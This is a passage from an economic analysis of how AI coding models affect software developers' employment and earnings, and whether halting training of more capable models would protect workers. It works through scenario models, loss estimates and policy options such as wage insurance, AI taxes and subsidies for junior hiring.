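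This result is encouraging for developers who already have jobs, but less so for graduates, because everyone in the Swedish study was already working in the occupation when the decline began. Cutting recruitment protects existing staff but makes it harder for newcomers to get in.

Graduates may not lose much by missing out on a technology boom. *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers' Earnings* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) found that skilled French workers who entered technology during the 1990s boom started on 5% more than similar workers in other sectors, but earned 6% less fifteen years later. A later version, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), attributes this to skills that quickly became obsolete and rules out the crash that followed as the cause.

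Several things could make the loss larger than in a recession. Recessions end, but coding models will probably keep improving. AI also threatens many of the office jobs that computer science graduates might take instead. Recovery usually depends on changing employers, which Americans have done less often since 2022. High-paying subjects used to give some protection, but Altonji, Kahn and Speer found in *Cashier or Consultant?* that the subject studied made much less difference around the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 than in earlier recessions.

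Direct evidence on recent graduates is limited. The Census Bureau working paper found that initial earnings fell 13% for new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, but those degrees include more than computer science, and the paper can't show how long the loss will last.

### One graduate's loss over ten years

Suppose a graduate expects to earn $80,000 in their first year as a developer and $6,000 more each year after that, for a total of $1,070,000 over ten years. The salary is invented, and the example ignores inflation, taxes and time out of work. The table shows what the graduate would lose in four cases.

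| What happens | Loss over ten years | Share of expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 9% less at first, with the gap closing steadily over ten years | $48,500 | 4.5% |
| Earns 13% less at first, with the gap closing in the same way | $70,100 | 6.5% |
| Earns 25% less for two years, then enters software as a beginner | $137,500 | 12.9% |
| Earns 25% less for all ten years | $267,500 | 25.0% |

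The first case resembles the Canadian recessions, and the second starts from the Census figure. In the third, the graduate loses $41,500 during the two years outside software and another $96,000 afterwards, because they stay two raises behind their classmates.

Governments share these losses. If the graduate would have paid a quarter of the missing income in tax, the third case costs the government about $34,000. It may recover some of this by taxing the employer's extra profit, but less if it taxes profits at a lower rate than wages. Spending on benefits probably won't rise much. Von Wachter explains that new entrants have seldom worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance, and that only those without a college education make more use of food aid and public health insurance. So graduates and their families bear most of the loss. All of this is inferred from how taxes and benefits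 work, and it leaves out any extra tax revenue if AI makes the economy grow faster.

### Who gets the saved wages?

Part of the money that employers save on programmers goes to AI companies. Let *w* be the monthly cost of a developer, *c* the monthly AI bill per developer, and *g* the rise in finished work per developer. The share of the saved wages that goes on AI is

*c*/(*gw*)

The company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code by April 2026. The table assumes a developer costs $12,000 a month and shows the saving on the amount of software one developer used to produce in a month.

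| Rise in finished work per developer | Wages saved | AI bill | Share of saved wages spent on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $571 | $815 | 143% |
| 12% | $1,286 | $764 | 59% |
| 30% | $2,769 | $658 | 24% |
| 50% | $4,000 | $571 | 14% |

Chen and Stratton's data are consistent with a rise of at most 12% in finished work at firms that adopted coding agents. With a 12% rise, AI companies would receive more than half of the saving. Most firms probably spend less than this one did, since it paid for unlimited use. AI companies also pay much of their revenue to chip makers and data centres.

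The same AI bill is much larger relative to pay where wages are low. If a developer costs $12,000 a month, finished work has to rise by 7% to cover the bill. If a developer in India costs $2,000 a month, it has to rise by 43%. Low pay therefore gives outsourced workers some protection from being replaced by their own employers. That protection won't help if American clients use AI to do the work in the United States, and it will weaken as AI gets cheaper.

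Employers and their customers share what remains of the saving. Competition shifts more of it to customers, as the price pressure on Indian companies suggests. Firms that write their own software can keep the saving until they have to offer their customers better terms.

Experienced developers have gained jobs, and according to some reports, senior pay has jumped. But Crane and Soto found no break in the trend of coders' average pay, so employers show little sign of sharing much of the saving with developers in general.

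The gains to people without training are the hardest to measure. Chin and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on work-related ChatGPT messages that researchers could link to a particular occupation's tasks. In 43.5% of these messages, the task belonged to an occupation other than the user's. The figure covers all kinds of work, not just coding, and reflects what people attempt rather than what they finish.

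Some of these gains come at a freelancer's expense. Suppose a freelancer would charge a shop owner $500 for a booking page. If the page is worth $600 to the owner, building it with AI saves the owner $500 that the freelancer would have earned. If it is worth only $200, the owner would never have hired anyone, so the owner gains and nobody loses. Web development's falling share of Upwork postings may partly reflect the first case, but the second doesn't show up in any market data.

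### Gains that could pay for the losses

Economists often judge a change by asking whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still be better off. They call this the Kaldor–Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed it in 1939. A change can pass the test even if the winners never pay anything. If they do pay, and nobody ends up worse off, the result is a Pareto improvement.

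In American software, the gains from automated coding might be large enough to cover coders' losses. At $12,000 a month each, the 5.8 million coders in Crane and Soto's count cost their employers about $835 billion a year. If finished work per developer rose by 12% and employers paid $856 a month per developer for AI, the net saving would be about $36 billion a year. Suppose AI also caused the whole shortfall of about 550,000 coders, and each of them lost $137,500 over ten years. The total loss would be about $76 billion, which the winners could cover with a little over two years of savings.

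This calculation probably exaggerates the American losses, since AI is only one cause of the shortfall, but it leaves out freelancers and workers in India. The gains are also uncertain. Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in finished work, and if the true rise is below 7%, an employer with this AI bill would save nothing. In that case, automated coding might have failed the test so far, even if it passes easily later.

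Passing the test doesn't help a graduate who receives no payment. If a million customers each save $50, together they gain about as much as 364 graduates lose at $137,500 each. The test counts a dollar as equally valuable to customers and graduates, even though the customers would hardly notice $50 and each graduate would lose more than a year's salary.

Workers who lose out when coding is automated have little reason, judging by the past, to expect compensation. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, writes that policymakers have failed to shield, retrain or compensate workers effectively when robots took over their jobs or trade moved them abroad. Jacobson and colleagues write that governments try anyway because they think fairness requires it or because they need the political support of those who lose out. The second reason doesn't apply to workers in other countries. The United States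 could tax the companies and customers that save money on software and use the revenue to compensate American graduates, but a tester in Bengaluru has no vote there, even if an American bank receives most of the saving.

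## Would stopping protect the workers who bear the cost?

A stop would prevent the job losses that only better models could cause. Employers could still cut jobs using the models they already have, and would probably cut more as they learned to use them. Young developers' employment was already falling when models were far weaker than today's, so the decline could continue for years after a stop.

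### The Korinek and Jones scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) models the US economy, separating what AI can do from how widely people use it. Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, has an interest in the subject.

The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up about 62% of workers, and all others. AI directly affects only the cognitive group. Let *m* be the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, and *d* the share of that work for which people use it. AI then takes part in *m* × *d* of all work. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put *m* at 14% and *d* at 10%, which gives 1.4%.

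Some AI use automates a task and some complements the worker. Automation reduces demand for cognitive workers, and those who lose their jobs need time to find other work because a programmer, for example, can't quickly become an electrician.

| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
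| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 56% in the substantial scenario and to 45% in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median expectations led to results close to the substantial scenario.

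Cognitive workers lose heavily in every version of the extreme scenario, but whether they lose mainly pay or jobs depends on how slowly pay adjusts. If pay adjusted at once, cognitive wages would end up 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed. In the main version, half the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed closes each year. If closing half the gap took seven years, cognitive wages would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Steady pay therefore doesn't show that developers' jobs are safe. ADP's payroll records, in which young developers' jobs have disappeared while base pay has held up, look more like the version in which pay adjusts slowly.

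### What a stop would change in the model

One rough way to estimate the effect of a stop is to suppose that it turns the extreme scenario into the substantial one. Employment in cognitive occupations, such as programming and management, would then fall by 3.9% instead of 21.5%. But GDP in 2030 would be about 18% lower than without the stop, and workers in other occupations, such as electricians and cleaners, would earn about 21% less.

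This comparison overstates the effect of a stop, because the scenarios also differ in ways that a ban on training better models would not directly control: how widely people use AI, how often they use it to automate, and how easily workers who lose their jobs find new ones.

The model's formulas allow a closer estimate. Let *ψ* be the share of AI use that automates, *ρ* the number of new human tasks created for each task automated, and *a* the productivity gain from AI, measured as a logarithm. The share of work that AI frees up is

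*x* = *md*[1 − *ρψ* − (1 − *ψ*)exp(−*a*/2)]

Once workers have finished moving between occupations, cognitive employment has fallen by about

0.6 × *x*/(1 − *x*)

where 0.6 is the number of other workers for each cognitive worker. In the next table, a stop freezes *m* and *a*, while everything else changes as it does in each scenario. The results without a stop differ slightly from the published ones because this formula leaves out the delays in finding work and adjusting pay.

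| | Fall in cognitive employment, substantial | Fall in cognitive employment, extreme |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Stop, if existing models can affect 14% of tasks | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Stop, if they can affect 20% | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| Stop, if they can affect 30% | 4.2% | 11.3% |

If existing models can already affect 30% of tasks, a stop would prevent almost none of the losses in the substantial scenario and about half of those in the extreme one. The 14% estimate probably understates the share of tasks that existing models can affect. It comes from Massenkoff and McCrory's exposure measure, which reflects what people were using Claude for in late 2025 and leaves out tasks that models could do but few people had tried. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

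The losses that would remain after a stop may be smaller than the extreme column shows, since employers might automate less with weaker models. But a stop could also speed up adoption, because firms that have been waiting for the next model before reorganising their work would no longer have a reason to wait.

The model has other limits. It ends in 2030 and leaves out robots and catastrophic risks. It puts programmers in the same group as managers and nurses, so it can't show what would happen to programmers alone. It also assumes that anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the going wage there, so it leaves out the lasting losses that Jacobson and colleagues measured in Pennsylvania.

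### Evidence that would tell the losses apart

If the spread of existing models is causing job losses, employment should fall at each firm after it adopts AI, even when no new model has come out. If better models are the cause, losses should increase soon after major releases, including at firms that adopted AI long before. The clearest test would compare firms that upgrade with similar firms that keep using an older model.

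Researchers would need to know which models each firm uses and how heavily, and to link this to payroll records. Tawil points out that the Census Bureau's survey can't show any of this because most of its questions call for a yes or no answer. He suggests that the Department of Labor work with AI developers and payroll companies to publish better data. He would track how capable and reliable the models are, how much firms spend on them, and whether wages and job advertisements suggest that AI is replacing workers or helping them.

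In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory saw no significant impact of AI in the United States, based on 18 months of the company's research. Amodei had warned a month earlier that AI might cause lasting job losses. Both could be right if most of the losses come from models that nobody has built yet, which is when a stop would help workers most.

### Why speed matters

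The best argument for slowing AI to protect workers is that a labour market can absorb only so many displaced people at a time. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two economies in which AI eventually automates the same 35% of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in one economy and 4.4 years in the other.

Displaced workers in his model need help to move into new jobs, such as training places, instructors and credentials. If *U* is the number of people waiting and *Z* is the most the system can handle in a year, the number who find new work each year is

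*Z*(1 − exp(−1.26*U*/*Z*))

With no queue, the average wait is about nine and a half months. If the system can handle at most 2.6% of the workforce a year, the average wait rises to about a year when 1% of the workforce is waiting and to more than two years when 5% is waiting. At 5%, more people also give up, retire early or claim disability benefits.

Faster adoption raises the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force from 8% to 26%. To make up for this, AI would have to raise labour productivity by at least 7.2% by the time adoption is complete, or by 12% if the free time of people who stop working is given no value. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of the productivity gain, 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest estimate exceeds 7.2%, and none reaches 12%.

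Employers have little reason to take the queue into account. When a worker loses a job at the busiest time, others in the queue wait longer, which costs them about 1.3 years of average earnings. If the worker lost the job five years later, that cost would be less than half a year's earnings. An employer that doesn't pay this cost may automate even when waiting would be better for society.

The main weakness is that nobody has measured how many people the training system can handle. If it could handle twice as many, the required productivity gain would fall from 7.2% to 3.4%, so governments could add training places instead of slowing AI.

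Levy Yeyati's argument is also about adoption, which a stop on training wouldn't slow directly, because employers could still adopt existing models as fast as they liked. A stop might reduce the total amount of automation, and in his model, cutting that total from 35% of work to 25% lowers the required gain to 3.8%. A temporary tax on using the technology would target the speed of adoption more directly. Lehr and Restrepo find in *Optimal Gradualism* that such taxes can make society better off when people need time to adjust.

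### The reply: help people directly

Helping workers directly would usually cost much less than giving up growth. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) similarly finds, using a different model, that a tax on workers whom AI helps can restore the wages of those it replaces without leaving anyone worse off.

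The missing American coders might lose $76 billion over ten years. A stop that lowered US GDP by 1% for one year would cost about four times as much. So protecting programmers can't justify a stop by itself, although preventing a catastrophe might.

Compensating workers is harder to afford when AI replaces many of them without producing much more. In one such case, Korinek and colleagues find that AI raises GDP by 7.2%, but compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

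The money may also never arrive. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers this large in response to a new technology. Tristan Harris, a former ethicist at Google, calls AI "NAFTA 2.0" (Angelo, 2026, *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*), after the trade agreement that critics blame for American job losses. Workers who expect similar treatment have some reason to prefer a stop, even an expensive one, to a promise of help. Income support wouldn't restore the bargaining power that Lovely wants workers to keep, either.

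Direct help for workers may also fail to stop employers from automating too much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that each firm ignores most of the sales that other firms lose when its laid-off workers spend less. Suppose AI can do a $10,000-a-month job for $3,000, and the lost job reduces sales across the industry by $3,500. With ten equal firms, the one that automates saves $7,000 and loses only $350 in sales, so it will automate as long as fitting AI into its work costs less than $6,650. The firms as a group lose money if that cost is above $3,500.

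In the model, basic income doesn't change this incentive. Retraining and giving workers shares reduce the problem, but only a tax on automation removes it. The argument is weak for software alone, because laid-off programmers were never important customers for the business software they wrote. It is stronger if AI displaces workers across most of the economy.

### Anthropic's proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that policy could gain time by slowing job losses and supporting the people affected. He called for better measurement of AI's effects, wage insurance, tax incentives for employers to keep staff, training grants and better job matching. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he expects that many people will need long-term support, such as a universal basic income paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or by a higher capital gains tax. He would accept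 some inefficiency because he expects AI's productivity gains to cover the cost.

Anthropic (2026) published a fuller plan at the same time, with measures for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and higher than any historical peak. At 10%, the company would support rules that slow the displacement of workers, if every firm had to follow them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also committed $200 million, but found few details of how the company would spend it. Divided among 550,000 missing coders, that would be about $360 each.

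The unemployment trigger is a poor fit for software. If all 550,000 of those people were out of work, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about a third of a percentage point. Even in the substantial scenario, the rate is 4.6% in 2030, far below the level at which Anthropic would slow displacement. The company also recommends watching other signs, including pay and underemployment. Governments should watch hiring in each occupation as well.

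### Five ways to help

Policies that share the gains from AI reach different people, and some would miss the young developers who have lost most.

| Policy | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers | People who lose a job and take one with lower pay |
| Tax on AI use or computing power | AI companies and their customers | Nobody, until the government spends the money |
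| Public shares in AI companies | The companies' owners, or taxpayers if the government buys the shares | Everyone, but only a little each |
| Subsidy for junior hiring | Taxpayers | New developers, and employers who would have hired them anyway |
| Shorter hours at the same pay | Employers, then their customers | Mostly people who already have jobs |

*Wage insurance* pays part of the difference between a worker's old and new salaries for a limited time. If a developer who earned $120,000 took a job at $80,000, a scheme that covered half the gap for two years would pay $40,000. The evidence for wage insurance is better than for most alternatives. American research cited by Anthropic found that it got more people back to work, and that the government recovered its costs through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Results in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.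 Graduates who never got a programming job would receive nothing, because they have no old salary to insure.

Taxes on AI could apply to computing power, revenue or tokens. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI is harder to tax than physical machines because it is intangible and easy to move. The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), for example, finds that a tax becomes worthwhile once cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs.

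A modest tax could still raise useful sums. If employers spent $856 a month on AI for each of America's 5.8 million coders, as the company that He and colleagues studied did, a 10% tax on that spending would raise about $6 billion a year, compared with the average of $7.6 billion a year that coders lose in the example above. But most employers spend less than that company, and a tax on tokens would also discourage uses that help workers.

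*Public shares* would give people part of AI companies' profits without requiring them to show that AI had cost them a job. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies, but admits that they would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. President Trump has also talked about AI companies "giving back something to the public", according to Fortune. A public fund that held $300 billion of AI shares and paid out 4% a year would distribute $12 billion, or about $35 per American. The same amount would more than cover the coders' losses. McCluskey estimates that even a two-year pause would immediately cut the value of AI developers by 69%, so a stop could greatly shrink such a fund.

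*Subsidies for junior hiring* address the problem most directly but could be very expensive. In the earlier example of a company that trains a junior developer, AI made the junior's work worth about $50,000 a year less. A subsidy of that size would offset the company's loss and restore its incentive to hire. But if employers would hire 81 juniors without the subsidy and 100 with it, the government would subsidize 100 jobs to create 19, at about $263,000 a year for each extra job. Subsidizing only hires above a company's previous level would cost less, although companies might manipulate their figures.

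The closest evidence comes from schemes that pay employers to keep staff. They can preserve jobs during a downturn, according to Anthropic, but may also support unproductive firms and attract fraud. It would be cheaper to stop favouring machines in the tax system. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, in proposals collected by Anthropic, points out that American companies can deduct the full cost of AI systems immediately but face limits on deductions for training staff.

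*Shorter hours* would spread the remaining work among more people. In 2024 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to reduce the standard US workweek from 40 hours to 32 over four years without cutting pay. His office has since warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs within ten years. Unlike Amodei's proposals, the bill would give workers a share of the gains as free time and make employers pay for it directly.

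Paying programmers the same weekly wage for 32 hours instead of 40 would raise the cost of each hour by 25%, but Chen and Stratton's data are consistent with at most a 12% rise in finished work after firms adopted coding agents. Employers would therefore pay about 12% more for the same amount of software, which would give them another reason to automate. The bill would also leave out many programmers, because American overtime rules exempt a lot of salaried computer professionals.

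According to Brookings, other legislators and candidates favour public wealth funds, taxes on tokens, and unemployment insurance generous enough for white-collar salaries. Such insurance, like wage insurance, would mainly help experienced programmers.

Retraining is the traditional alternative to all of these. An Anthropic review of 56 randomised American studies found that each offer of a training place cost about $13,000 and raised earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. The government got back more than half of its spending. Even if the gain lasted ten years, it would make up only about 7% of the $137,500 loss in the graduate example. Tawil adds that technical courses have tended to work better than courses in sales or services, but technical jobs now seem to be among the most exposed to AI.

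### Workers abroad

These policies would help only the workers a government chose to cover. American wage insurance would do nothing for a tester in Bengaluru or a freelance designer in Bangladesh, even if an American client had replaced them with an American model. Many of these workers can't rely on their own governments either. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's people have any form of social protection.

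Amodei wants the democracies in his proposed coalition to coordinate their economic support, because unemployment can spread across borders. He doesn't propose that rich countries pay for workers in poor ones.

A stop that held worldwide would have an advantage over direct help. It would delay the next generation of coding models for clients of Indian firms as well as for American employers, without any government having to find and pay each person affected. But clients could still use existing models to replace outsourced testing and maintenance, and workers abroad who lost their jobs would get no compensation.
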